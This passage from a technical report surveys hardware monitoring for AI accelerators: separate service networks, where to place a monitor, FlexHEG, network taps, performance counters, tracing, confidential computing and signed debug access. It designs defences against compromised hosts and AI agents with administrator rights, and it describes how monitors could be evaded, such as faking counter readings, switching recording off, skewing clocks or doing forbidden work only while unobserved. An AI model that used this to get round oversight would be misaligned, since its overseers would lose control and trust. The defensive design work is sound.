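| Cray XC | Voltages, temperatures and power | Yes |
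| Cray XC | GPU memory-error totals | Yes, unless the GPU's firmware is also hostile |
| Cray XC | Processor, memory and PCIe errors sent by the kernel | No, though some processor errors may remain in the out-of-band history |
| IBM Power | Machine checks analysed by firmware | Only if that firmware runs on the service processor |

The reports that survive mostly describe a node's physical condition, while those that would reveal tampering with memory or settings tend to start in the node's own software. An AI cluster that copied these supercomputers exactly would therefore have a dependable record of its temperatures but a much less dependable one of its errors. To improve the error record, the cluster would need to connect the accelerator's error records directly to the separate network, so that the monitor could read them before the driver did.

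### What an AI cluster could copy

The separate wiring is the easiest part to copy. Monitoring needs little network capacity. If 10,000 accelerators each sent a kilobyte of status data every second, they would use 80 megabits a second, less than the capacity of one of Blue Gene/L's 100-megabit control links. Ordinary servers already have some of the hardware. *JTAG Master function for embedded debug and test*, a blog post by ASSET InterTech, which sells such tools, describes Microsoft server designs in which the service processor is connected to the main processor's JTAG circuits.

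A separate processor and a central event log also transfer well, provided the log is on a machine where the monitored nodes can add entries but cannot change or delete them.

Blue Gene's most useful feature may be its ability to act on a node without the cooperation of the node's software. The host computer could end jobs and change the routing between sections of the machine. Gara describes link chips that could bypass a section of 512 nodes if one of the nodes failed, and programs on the nodes had no control over the routing. In an AI cluster, the monitor could similarly tell a network switch to disconnect a single server. Even if the server's software ignored an order to stop, it could not restore a connection that the switch had closed.

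Automatic responses waste more work in AI training. If a run on 10,000 accelerators saves its progress every 30 minutes, ending it at a random moment wastes 15 minutes of work on average, or 2,500 accelerator-hours. An attacker who could forge fatal events might use them to disrupt training. When a node reports an event about itself, disconnecting that node and continuing with a spare would often be a better first response.

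Blue Gene's designers assumed that whoever ran the service node was entitled to do anything with the machine. AI clusters can't rely on that assumption. If a cluster's owner gives an AI agent an administrator's account on the service node, the monitor and the computation it monitors are under the same control, even if their networks are physically separate.

### The service network as a target

The main objection to a service network is that it gives an attacker one place from which to control everything. Without one, an attacker might have to break into servers one by one. Blue Gene/L's service network could be used to rewrite the memory of any of its 65,536 nodes. In *Petascale System Management Experiences*, Desai (2008) calls the control system of Blue Gene/L's successor, Blue Gene/P, "a nerve center for system management".

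The early designs relied heavily on keeping outsiders off the network. Blue Gene/L's FPGAs took their commands as raw UDP packets, which have no built-in proof of who sent them, over a network that Almási and colleagues call "trusted". IBM required Blue Gene/Q's control networks to be private as well. But Blue Gene/Q's service node was also connected to the site's general network so that administrators could log in, and an attacker who took over that computer could reach the control networks.

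One safeguard is to make reporting one-way, using an optical link with a transmitter at the server and only a receiver at the monitor. This link cannot carry commands back, whatever software runs at either end. An intruder who took over the monitor could hide or falsify reports but could not use the link to reach the servers. The monitor can't request lost messages, so each server has to number its messages and repeat the important ones. The monitor also can't send test pings, so it has to rely on regular status messages to detect a broken link.

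A one-way link can still leak secrets. A model with 70 billion parameters occupies 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending that through a single link at a kilobyte a second would take more than four years, but an attacker who could use all 10,000 links at once would need about four hours. Reports should therefore have a short, fixed format with little room for arbitrary data, which would also make it harder to attack the monitor with malformed messages.

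A cluster needs a control network to carry commands for start-up, repair and emergency shutdown. These commands are usually protected by authentication. Each one carries a cryptographic code and a counter, as alerts on a shared link do, and the controller on the board checks both before acting. This stops someone who has access only to the cables, but not someone who has stolen the key or is entitled to use it. The most dangerous commands, such as replacing firmware, could require signatures from two people at different organisations. Shutdowns for overheating or leaks should work locally without a signature, because waiting for one could destroy the hardware.

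The remaining option is to separate reading from control. JTAG on Blue Gene/L used the same wires for both, so anyone who could read a node's counters through it could also reach the node's reset. A designer could program the board's FPGA to pass on only read commands, but that filter could itself be changed. On Blue Gene/Q, for example, the service card could load a new configuration into the FPGAs of its node boards. A fixed circuit that copies selected error records to the reporting link, with no connection for writing, avoids this problem because it cannot be reconfigured.

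Together, these measures create two service networks, which need more cabling and add parts that can fail. The added complexity is easiest to justify where the operator is itself part of the threat. With separate networks, an intruder on the reporting network could cut off the monitor's data but couldn't command a server. Someone who broke into the control network could halt the whole cluster, but the monitor would still be able to detect it.

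## Choosing where the monitor sits

A circuit that copies error records onto a separate network still needs a monitor to read them and decide on a response. A designer can put that monitor almost anywhere between the arithmetic circuits and the edge of the data centre. A monitor closer to the accelerator can read more signals and respond sooner. But it shares more with the chip it monitors, such as power, clocks and a manufacturer, and is harder to add to existing machines.

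### Five positions

A monitor on the accelerator's die can connect directly to error registers and internal buses. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly already contain 10 to 40 small processor cores, and that the control processor built from some of them can access the whole GPU. Tampering with a signal that never leaves the die also requires rare equipment, such as a focused ion beam.

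The die is the only place where a designer can put protection in thousands of locations. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes small "security blocks" that each do a simple but essential job, such as routing data. A block stops working if it has not recently received a signed licence. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. The blocks enforce permission to run and don't report errors, but a designer could spread detectors across a chip in the same way.

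A separate die in the same package, often called a chiplet, can have its own clock and come from a different manufacturer, but it receives only the signals that the accelerator's designer routes to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting a processor inside the accelerator's stacked memory, where it could read the model's data directly. A die stacked on top of the accelerator can connect to points across the chip's surface, but it sits in the path of the heat or the power supply.

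A monitor on the board could be the service processor, the network card or a card in a spare slot. It can measure power and temperature, and may be able to read the accelerator's memory. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might falsify those readings as they pass through several other components. A monitor outside the server has access only to the traffic on the server's network links.

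| Position | What it can observe | Reaction time | What it shares with the accelerator | Adding it to existing machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator die | Error registers, internal buses, counters | Nanoseconds | Power, heat, manufacturer, often clocks | Only as new firmware on cores already there |
| Separate die in the package | Signals routed to it | Tens of nanoseconds | Package, heat, often power | Not possible |
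| Stacked on the accelerator | Signals from all over the chip | Nanoseconds | Package, heat, power | Not possible |
| On the board | Power, temperature, sometimes memory | Microseconds | Board and its power supply | Possible with a new card or module |
| On the network links | Traffic | Microseconds to cut a link, hours or more for an audit | Only the cable | Possible, if guards can secure the building |

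The reaction times are order-of-magnitude estimates based on ordinary signal delays. An H100 can move about 3 terabytes a second to and from its memory, which is about 3 megabytes in a microsecond and 45 terabytes in 15 seconds. A monitor on the board is therefore too slow to keep one corrupted value out of a calculation, but it is fast enough to stop a job.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add new hardware to all the leading accelerators, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to fall out of use at the frontier. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, when the study appeared, the changeover would end between late 2028 and early 2033. Changes to firmware or add-on parts might take two to four years if they fit easily into existing machines. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets requirements for protecting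 AI systems from the most capable attackers, advises AI companies to approach chip makers while a chip is still being designed, because they can't influence the design later.

A function on the die can still depend on the host. According to the same standard, memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a protected environment in the host's processor.

### The safety island

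Car engineers faced a similar choice earlier. Self-driving cars need fast processors, but these often lack the safeguards that car safety standards demand. Some car platforms, including NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX Orin, therefore pair a fast processor with a small, highly dependable microcontroller, called a safety island. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (Abella, Cazorla and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea into a general design for supervising high-performance chips, using open-source parts.

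The island limits each program's use of the main chip's shared resources, such as caches and internal connections, and can stall a program that exceeds its limit. It also counts or records traffic and errors on the chip. It contains faults, for example by resetting a component or by running a calculation twice and comparing the results.

A watchdog on the island checks components much as OpenTitan's pings do, and raises an interrupt on the island's own processor if one does not answer in time. Abella and colleagues expect the watchdog to have its own clock and power supply. It could then detect a stopped clock, which OpenTitan's escalation receivers would miss because they run on the clock that stopped.

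Designers can connect the island to the main chip closely or loosely. Close coupling wires it into the chip's internal buses, so it can observe them directly and respond almost at once, but each new chip design needs its own connections. Loose coupling puts the island on a chiplet with a standard interface. The same chiplet can serve many products, and it gets a separate clock and power almost automatically, but it can't access some buses and takes longer to respond.

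Car engineers decide where to place a monitor by setting the longest acceptable time between a fault and its control. An accelerator's designer could do the same for each alert. A monitor must be closely coupled to keep damaged data out of a result, but a loosely coupled one is enough to alert an operator that someone has changed a mask setting.

Two features of the island would have to change before it could resist tampering. First, the main chip's memory-management hardware controls which registers the island may read. Abella and colleagues want those permissions to stay adjustable while the chip runs, but acknowledge that the mechanism for adjusting them could become a single point of failure. A tamper-resistant version should fix the permissions at start-up. Second, the island runs ordinary safety software under a hypervisor (a program that keeps other programs apart), which makes it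 far too large for engineers to verify completely.

Only part of the design existed in 2023. A six-core chip called SELENE already had a circuit that measured traffic on its own buses, but Abella and colleagues left open how to adapt that circuit to measure traffic inside another chip, as an accelerator's monitor would need to do.

### FlexHEG and its Interlock

The safety island protects against faults. Petrie and Aarne designed FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) for cases where the accelerator's owner might be the adversary. FlexHEG would let an AI developer prove claims about how it uses its chips, such as the size of a training run, without revealing the model.

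The Guarantee Processor is a small computer that checks whether the accelerator's work follows agreed rules. Its design is published, and authorised parties can update the rules. Ideally it would be about as fast as one of the 192 compute units on a Blackwell chip, so it could repeat random samples of the accelerator's calculations.

The Secure Enclosure is a physical barrier around the accelerator and the Guarantee Processor. One version shows inspectors that someone has opened it, and another disables the accelerator when sensors detect a break-in. Both must let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to build, but technicians need access to the hardware inside. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware problems caused most of the unexpected interruptions.

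The Interlock is a component on the accelerator's data path that gives the Guarantee Processor direct access to the data going in and out. If accelerator A has to send training results to accelerator B in another server, the transfer works like this:

1. Before the job starts, the operator declares which devices will exchange data. A's Guarantee Processor looks up B's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only B can read. It may also have to ask an outside authority for permission to connect.
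2. A's Guarantee Processor generates a random session key, loads it into A's encryption circuit and sends B an encrypted copy.
3. A finishes its calculation and passes the results to its Interlock, which is the only way out of the enclosure.
4. The Interlock holds the results in a buffer that the Guarantee Processor can read. It attaches a record of how many operations each accelerator has contributed to them.
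5. The encryption circuit encrypts the results, adds a code that would reveal any change, and sends them over the ordinary network.
6. B's Interlock checks the code, decrypts the results, merges A's record with its own and passes the results to B.

The record needs a separate entry for each accelerator. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to accelerator B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would return 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again to get 5,000. With separate entries, each Interlock keeps the highest figure it has received for each accelerator, and the sum is correctly 3,000. A record covering a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes.

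A uses the same session key for all recipients, because AI training often involves sending the same data to many chips. Someone who compromised one recipient could therefore forge messages from A. Petrie and Aarne suggest that A occasionally sign a summary of what it has sent, using a private key that no recipient holds.

The encryption workload depends on where the Interlock sits. At roughly 75 operations per byte, and with an H100 capable of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, the equivalent share of the chip's computing power is

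share = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵).

That gives 11 per cent for all memory traffic (3 terabytes a second), 3 per cent for the fast links between neighbouring GPUs (900 gigabytes a second) and 0.5 per cent for the connection to the wider network (128 gigabytes a second). Petrie and Aarne favour the network card for a third-party project, because modern cards already encrypt data at high speed and can be swapped for another manufacturer's. An Interlock there could not directly observe data that neighbouring GPUs exchange over their fast links.

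The Interlock handles only the data entering and leaving the accelerator, which makes it easier to adapt to new chips but less useful for alerts. A corrected memory error or a changed mask setting may not change that data, so the Guarantee Processor would need a separate connection to the accelerator's error records. Once the processor received an alert, however, it could use the Interlock to stop the accelerator from exchanging data, whatever the driver did.

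FlexHEG is a design study. The existing prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures an accelerator's power use and does not sit on its data path. They estimate that developing a complete system would cost 10 to 100 million dollars.

### A guard stacked on the chip

*3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, 2025) proposes stacking a safety chip on the processors in cars, drones and medical devices. The guard layer would collect readings of power, temperature and activity from sensors across the main chip and look for unusual patterns. It would also run "shadow" AI models on the same inputs, compare their answers with the main model's, and take over during an attack.

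They describe three ways to stack the two chips and one way to place them side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon that carries the wiring between chips. Only the layout with the guard on top and both chips facing the same way needs vertical wires, called vias, through the main chip.

Kurshan and colleagues did not build or simulate the guard layer. They provide diagrams, outline five software agents and estimate costs, but give no detection rates, false-alarm rates or reaction times. The estimated extra manufacturing cost ranges from 3.75 per cent for expensive systems to nearly 60 per cent for the cheapest.

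The figures for the vias are also optimistic. Kurshan and colleagues estimate that 100,000 vias would use 0.47 per cent of the smallest chip they consider, which has an area of 150 square millimetres. That estimate counts only the vias themselves, which are 3 micrometres across. With the 10-micrometre spacing they assume, the vias would spread over 10 square millimetres, or 6.7 per cent of the chip, although some of the space between them might still hold circuits.

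The proposal is useful mainly for its layout, which gives a separately manufactured chip the reach of close coupling. Its guard layer would keep learning about new attacks, partly from cloud servers, so it could learn to ignore an event, as any learned detector could. A data-centre accelerator would also be harder to cover than a car's processor because it produces much more heat.

### Monitoring from outside the chip

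*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends giving much lower priority to efforts to build a trustworthy monitor into the chip, at least for agreements between rival states. Cankaya cites hardware trojans that change only the chemical doping of the silicon and are nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. The draft also notes that three decades of nuclear arms-control research produced no electronics that both sides trusted, except extremely simple chips.

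Cankaya would instead put network taps on the links into groups of perhaps a few hundred accelerators. Each tap computes hashes, which are short fingerprints of the traffic, and sends only those to the verifier. Anyone holding the original data can recompute its hash, but cannot feasibly find different data that has the same hash.

The tap belongs to the verifier, so the operator needs to know that it isn't leaking secrets. A passive splitter made of fused glass fibres gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends, and the operator checks the hashes by recomputing them. The operator's own equipment then retransmits the signal to remove any message hidden in its timing, and a second splitter lets the verifier confirm that the hashes have not changed. Each side has to trust only its own electronics, because both can inspect the splitters. Cankaya adds in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility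 of Secure Network Taps* that the tap's circuits can be simple enough for physical inspection if a separate cluster does the complicated checks.

Those checks happen later. The verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching data into a sealed set of computers on its own premises. The operator, the verifier and a third party each supply one of the systems inside. All three repeat the AI calculation, and the result leaves only if they agree. If a fraction p of the work breaks the rules and every check is accurate, n random checks will find at least one violation with probability

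1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is 0.1 per cent, 3,000 checks give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one violation, however large the data centre is. Sampling suits repeated violations. It is much less likely to catch a single brief event, such as someone turning off error recording, and that event may leave no trace in the traffic.

The taps could in principle be installed in existing data centres within months, and Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent. But the system depends on guards, cameras and inspections to ensure that every cable passes through a tap and that no hidden radio or power-line signal bypasses the taps. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify a tap of this kind for a data centre's outer links in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They note that it would make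 it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but would not directly prevent the work. They leave undeclared data centres to other methods.

The measured evidence is for a simpler method that looks only at the amount of traffic. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured traffic between two servers with two NVIDIA A100s each. Training sent about 1 to 3 gigabytes a second, while generating text with a trained model averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. A training method that communicates less often cut total training traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. At their proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second, sending 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours, while sending 10 terabytes would take almost four months.

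However, their monitoring program, which took a reading every 15 seconds, ran on the servers themselves, so a compromised host could falsify its results, just as it could falsify Rahman and Tajdari's GPU readings. Counting traffic in the switch or on the cable would avoid this. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that two other groups have built prototype taps.

### What each side gives up

A monitor on or near the chip cannot be deployed quickly, and its designer has to rely on the manufacturer. This trade-off is reasonable when the threat is a compromised driver or an AI agent with administrator rights, since neither can alter the silicon. It is much harder to accept when the chip's maker is in a rival country, because an inspector would need to show that a complex chip contains no hidden circuit.

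A monitor outside the chip has no access to memory errors, mask settings or anything else that stays inside the server. The operator has to store large amounts of traffic, or be able to reproduce it, and the building needs constant physical security. The approach also can't help with stolen chips, whereas Petrie's off-switch could disable them wherever they were once their licences ran out.

An outside monitor also needs a protected alert path. Cankaya lists securing this path as an open question for the case where processors belonging to parties that distrust each other disagree and an alarm must be raised.

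*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes an intermediate design that routes all of a server's traffic through an "interlock" that belongs to the verifier and sits outside the server. The verifier tests how well a permitted calculation predicts a randomly chosen output. The better the prediction, the less hidden information the output can contain. This design keeps FlexHEG's control of the data path without requiring either side to trust the other's hardware, but it still provides no access to error records.

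Hardware alerts need at least their detectors and error records on the accelerator, because the events happen there. The monitor that reads them can be on a separate chip on the board, with its own clock and power, and can signal a network switch to disconnect the server if the accelerator stops responding. Cankaya uses simple taps that can't be reprogrammed to collect evidence, and software that can change to interpret it. The same division works on an accelerator. The detectors and their connection to the monitor could be fixed, while thresholds and analysis stay adjustable in a separate processor that cannot alter or erase the original records.

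## Observing a running chip through debug ports and performance counters

An error record shows what failed but not what the chip was doing at the time. To find that out, engineers use four instruments that chip makers originally provided to track down bugs and slow code. The table lists them from least to most detailed. Its estimates are for an accelerator with 108 compute units (the number in an NVIDIA A100), a 2 GHz clock and 80 gigabytes of memory.

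| Instrument | Data produced | Effect on the program | Secrets it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance counters | About 100 bytes a second | Very small | The type and timing of the work |
| Execution trace | About 40 gigabytes a second | None, unless the trace data backs up | The program's path, and sometimes the data that determined it |
| Reading registers through a debug port | 4 kilobytes for 1,000 registers | Small or none, if the chip has a separate circuit for reading | Settings, errors and any keys in those registers |
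| Halting the chip and copying its state | 80 gigabytes | Stops it for seconds or hours | The model, users' text and keys |

### Performance counters

NVIDIA's *Profiling* describes twelve readings that operators can collect continuously, such as how busy the compute units are and how much data crosses each link. The software samples each reading once a second by default and at most ten times a second. If each reading takes 8 bytes, the default rate produces 96 bytes a second, or about 8 megabytes a day.

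Each reading is an average, so different kinds of activity can produce the same number. A reading of 20 per cent for the matrix-arithmetic circuits could mean that a fifth of them ran at full capacity the whole time, or that all of them did for a fifth of the time.

Software can also lose readings without anyone intending it. Some GPUs can't measure all twelve quantities at once, so NVIDIA's software switches between them, and it can return zeros if someone requests samples too often. Detailed profiling tools need the same counters, so NVIDIA advises operators to pause monitoring while those tools run. During the pause, every program that uses the monitoring service receives blank values. Alibaba Cloud's *Disable specific metric collection for GPU pods* (2025) tells customers to turn off part of the provider's default monitoring for the same reason. Customers can therefore limit what the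 provider can see of their work.

NVIDIA's GPUs since the Hopper generation have counters that add up activity continuously, so even infrequent sampling includes every burst. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports four weeks of use on 208 H100s, with no conflict seen with other profiling tools. But the software returns calculated percentages rather than the raw totals, and some of these depend on the clock speed, which the chip varies to save power. Compared with a detailed profiler, the readings for compute-unit activity were off by 28 percentage points on average, and by 2 after the researchers corrected for the clock. Anyone who controls the clock could distort the activity figures without touching a counter, so a monitor also needs a trustworthy clock reading.

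### Execution trace

A trace records the order in which a processor carries out its instructions. In RISC-V International's standard design, a hardware encoder beside the processor sends out packets, and a software decoder uses them to reconstruct the program's path. The decoder has a copy of the program, so the encoder only has to report which way the program went where more than one path was possible.

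Laghi, Manoni and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Trace for RISC-V*, added an encoder to a small processor. It produced 95.1 per cent less data than sending every instruction in full, and used 9.2 per cent more circuit resources. If a full instruction is 32 bits long, the trace needs about 1.6 bits per instruction. An accelerator whose 108 compute units each complete one instruction per cycle would produce

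108 × (2 × 10⁹) × 1.6 ÷ 8 ≈ 43 billion bytes a second.

That is about 450 million times the volume of the counter data, and would take up about 86 per cent of a 400-gigabit-per-second network link. The estimate is rough because the compression figure comes from a very different processor. AI programs have relatively few branches, so their traces might compress ten times better, but they would still be about 45 million times larger than the counter data.

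A practical design would keep only the most recent part of the trace in a buffer on the chip, overwriting the oldest data as new data arrives. One megabyte would hold 23 microseconds of activity from the whole accelerator, or 2.5 milliseconds from one compute unit. If an alert froze this buffer, as OpenTitan's alert handler freezes its snapshot, an investigator could see the steps that led up to the alert.

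The control processor is a better target for tracing than the compute units. It runs the firmware that configures much of the alert path, and at 1 GHz it would produce only about 200 megabytes of trace data a second. NVIDIA's control processor uses RISC-V, so a standard trace encoder could probably be adapted to it.

If the buffer fills faster than it empties, the encoder has to drop packets or the processor has to wait. Janarthanam, Behl and colleagues (2025), engineers at the AI chip maker Tenstorrent, call tracing a "non-intrusive method". Their design uses on-chip memory to absorb delays and detects stalls early to avoid losing packets. But a program with enough branches could overwhelm a buffer of any fixed size. The encoder should mark each gap so that an investigator doesn't mistake missing data for inactivity.

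RISC-V International's *RISC-V Trace Control Interface* (2024) standardises the controls for trace encoders, the funnels that merge their output and the sinks that store it. Someone could stop the trace at any of the three, so a designer has to protect all of them.

A trace of this kind contains no data, but it can still reveal some, because a program's path often depends on its data. For example, if a program skips multiplications by zero, the trace shows where the zeros are. In models that choose between "experts", the trace might reveal those choices, and researchers have already reconstructed users' text from such choices.

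### Reading registers and halting the chip

A debug port, which often follows the JTAG standard, lets engineers read or change a chip's internal state. A 10-megabit-per-second JTAG link could read 1,000 four-byte registers in about 3 milliseconds, ignoring the time taken by commands. Reading that many registers is enough to check the mask settings and error records in many parts of the chip, which makes register reading the best of the four instruments for inspecting the alert path itself.

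Halting the chip lets engineers copy everything it holds at one moment. Copying 80 gigabytes would take about 18 hours over the same JTAG link, but 1.6 seconds over a connection that carries 50 gigabytes a second. If 10,000 accelerators in a training run had to wait while one of them was copied, the pause would waste about 180,000 accelerator-hours with JTAG and about 4.4 with the faster connection. A complete copy can reveal damage that no counter would, but it doesn't show how the chip got into that state.

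### What the program should be unable to do

Observation is non-intrusive if the program produces the same results at the same speed as it would unobserved, so halting a chip is always intrusive. Counters and traces can be nearly non-intrusive because separate circuits do the recording. Blue Gene's engineers described reading counters over the machine's separate control network as non-intrusive.

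A non-intrusive instrument can still be easy to defeat. If the monitored program can turn it off, the program can control which activity the instrument records. If the program can alter the readings, the result may be worse, because a missing reading can trigger an alert but a plausible false one will not. Almusaddar and colleagues assumed that attackers could not tamper with the counters or the data collected from them. That assumption is reasonable for their attacker, an ordinary user of the GPU, but not for a compromised driver. NVIDIA's profiling interface also requires the software version of their system to run in the same software environment as the program it checks.

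A program that can tell when it is being observed can do forbidden work at other times. The simplest remedy is to leave the instrument on permanently, so that nothing changes on the chip when the monitor decides to keep the data. This is easy with counters. A trace encoder that never stops uses some extra power, but the monitor can discard most of its output. A program can detect a halt by checking an outside clock, but the operator can make halts less informative by mixing them with routine pauses, such as those for saving a training run's progress.

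Current GPUs mainly protect their counters from ordinary users. According to NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, drivers have by default allowed only administrators to access the counters since researchers showed in 2018 that they could leak information. A recent driver version, R610, adds separate permissions for measuring one program's activity, measuring the whole device and collecting a hardware trace. A person or AI agent with full administrator rights on the host always has all three.

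### What confidential computing turns off

Confidential computing on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs reverses the usual threat model by protecting a customer's work from the data centre's operator, including the host's operating system and the service processor. The customer's software runs in an encrypted virtual machine and is trusted. A safety monitor may have to treat that software as untrusted, and may itself run on the service processor, which confidential computing is designed to keep out.

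*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPU's full protection mode, CC-On, disables the performance counters because someone could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. CC-On also disables the JTAG debug port and limits the service processor to anonymous information about the card's health. A separate developer mode, CC-DevTools, keeps the encryption but restores access to the counters. The GPU's attestation report, a signed statement about its identity, firmware and settings, shows when CC-DevTools is on.

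NVIDIA reports that models running with the protection can answer requests at up to 98 per cent of their unprotected speed. For a monitor, losing the counters is a much bigger problem than this small slowdown.

NVIDIA has good reason to be cautious, because counters can leak information even to someone who cannot read them. *PAGE404* (2026) examines counters that track how often a GPU uses each region of the host's memory, so that the driver can move heavily used data closer. Customers on separate partitions of a GPU share these counters and the driver's routine for handling their signals, so one customer's work can delay another's. By measuring these delays, the researchers could spy on work in another partition. They could also infer what a customer with no work on the GPU was running on the host's processor. Designers can prevent this by giving each customer separate counters and signal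 handling, or by using monitoring counters that can't affect anyone's timing. NVIDIA (2025) lists partitioned GPUs among the features that its confidential mode does not support, so customers can't share a GPU this way in that mode.

The host also loses access to most of the GPU's control registers. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a paper for the MLSys conference, read all 4,194,304 four-byte fields in the region of addresses through which the host reaches an H100's registers:

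| Result of reading a field | Protection off | Protection on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

Gu and colleagues say in their conference slides that the barrier hides 99.78 per cent of control registers. That figure is the share of fields that read as zero, but most fields returned only an error code even before the barrier went up. A fairer measure is the number of non-zero values, which fell by 99.7 per cent, from about 333,000 to 1,042. The figure in the slides therefore gives roughly the right impression.

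As with AMD's cloaking circuit, software on the host can't tell whether a zero means there is no error, the register is hidden, or no register exists at that address. NVIDIA does not publish what the 1,042 readable fields do, and Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain why those fields need to stay accessible.

Some information still reaches the host. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes a host-readable register that changes whenever the GPU reports a new memory-access fault. The researchers consider the privacy risk low because such faults are rare. A change in this register is a nearly ideal signal for a monitor because it shows that a fault has occurred while the details stay encrypted.

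Hardware alerts therefore conflict with privacy much less than activity monitoring does. An uncorrectable memory error or a changed mask setting reveals almost nothing about a customer's data, so a confidential GPU could report both. However, confidential computing does not guarantee that the reports arrive. Gu and colleagues note that its threat model excludes attacks that only stop the GPU from working, and that a hostile host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop messages between the driver and the GPU. They recommend encrypting the queue information that makes this possible. A monitor would also need numbered messages and a separate route to detect missing reports.

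### Coarse totals and delayed release

As a compromise between monitoring activity and protecting customers' privacy, the GPU could add up its arithmetic, memory traffic and network traffic, and send only the totals to a trusted monitor every ten minutes, encrypted so that the host can't read them. A model that generates 50 tokens a second produces 30,000 in that time, so recovering individual words from the totals should be practically impossible. The totals would still reveal when a customer was busy, and possibly whether a model was being trained. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used readings taken every second, so someone would need to test how well ten-minute totals work.

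Coarse totals miss brief events. Three seconds of hidden work can change a ten-minute average by at most half a percentage point, which ordinary variation could easily hide. Coarse totals are better suited to detecting a long undeclared training run than a single forbidden action. The customer also has to trust the monitor with some information, but much less than a full set of counters would provide.

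Another compromise is to collect detailed readings but delay their release. The chip encrypts them, and the holders of the key release it after a month, or only if an investigation begins. Storing counter readings is affordable, since 10,000 accelerators sampled ten times a second would produce about 25 terabytes a month. A continuous trace from one accelerator would take up more than 100 petabytes.

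A delay protects secrets that expire, such as a temporary encryption key or the timing of a product launch, but it does little for model weights or medical conversations, which may remain sensitive for years. Delayed data also arrives too late to help anyone stop an event in progress. It works best alongside coarse totals, so that investigators have detailed evidence to examine when a total looks suspicious.

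### Opening a debug port with signed permission

An open debug port undermines every protection it can reach on the alert path. Someone who can write to registers through the port can mask an event, erase an error record or halt the monitor's processor, even if no software on the chip could do so. Permanently closing the port, for example by having the manufacturer blow a fuse, removes this risk. But everyone then has to rely on what the chip reports about itself, so inspectors cannot check whether the mask settings are correct and engineers cannot find out why a monitor failed.

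Debug authentication keeps the port closed until the chip receives signed permission:

1. The chip sends its serial number and a fresh random number to the person requesting access.
2. The holders of the signing key approve a permission that contains both numbers, the functions to open and a time limit.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits.
4. It alerts the monitor and opens only the listed functions.
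5. It closes the port when time runs out or the chip resets.

The random number stops anyone from reusing an old permission, and the serial number ties each permission to one chip. The list of functions matters most for privacy, because it can let an inspector read the registers that hold mask settings without any access to the customer's memory. Most inspections don't need write access, so inspectors could be given a separate read-only permission, which would prevent them from disabling the monitor by accident or on purpose.

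Signed debug access can't recover data lost before the port opened, so the chip has to preserve its error records and any frozen trace until then. Some chips could erase customer data before opening the port, which would protect the customer but might destroy the evidence. It is better to copy the permitted registers before erasing anything. The most powerful permissions should need signatures from two organisations in case someone steals a key, as should dangerous commands on a control network.

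### Attesting the debug state

An outsider also needs to know whether anyone has used the port, and attestation can show this without revealing anything about the customer's work. On NVIDIA's GPUs, the verifier first checks that the chip's certificates lead back to NVIDIA and that nobody has revoked them. It then checks the signature on the report and compares the report's measurements with approved values. According to Gu and colleagues, a report has 64 measurement records, each with a fingerprint of part of the firmware or configuration.

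An attestation report describes the chip only at the time of measurement. A change to NVIDIA's confidential mode takes effect only after a reset, so a verifier that requests a new report after every reset will notice it. A debug port that can open without a reset is harder to attest, because someone could open it, change a setting and close it between two reports. The chip should therefore report whether the port has opened since the last reset, and record each opening in a counter that nobody can lower. Even then, the report shows that someone had access, but not what they did.

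The verifier also has to trust the circuits and firmware that produce the report. Gu and colleagues found much of NVIDIA's system too closed to examine, so an outsider can check the report's signature more easily than the accuracy of its measurements.

A customer protecting private data should refuse a GPU whose attestation report shows CC-DevTools mode, while an inspector who relies on performance counters should refuse one whose report shows CC-On mode. A third mode could satisfy both by keeping the counters running and sending coarse totals only to an approved monitor. The report would then have to identify the monitor and its firmware, so that the customer could check what receives the totals.

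## Deciding what can be changed after manufacture, and by whom

An attestation report shows how a chip is set up, but an inspector still has to know which settings are acceptable. Fewer settings make this easier. A monitor with no settings would need only one inspection of its design, but nobody could correct it if a sensor broke or a new kind of attack appeared after the chip went on sale. The designer has to decide who can change each function of the monitor, and for how long.

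### Five ways to store a setting

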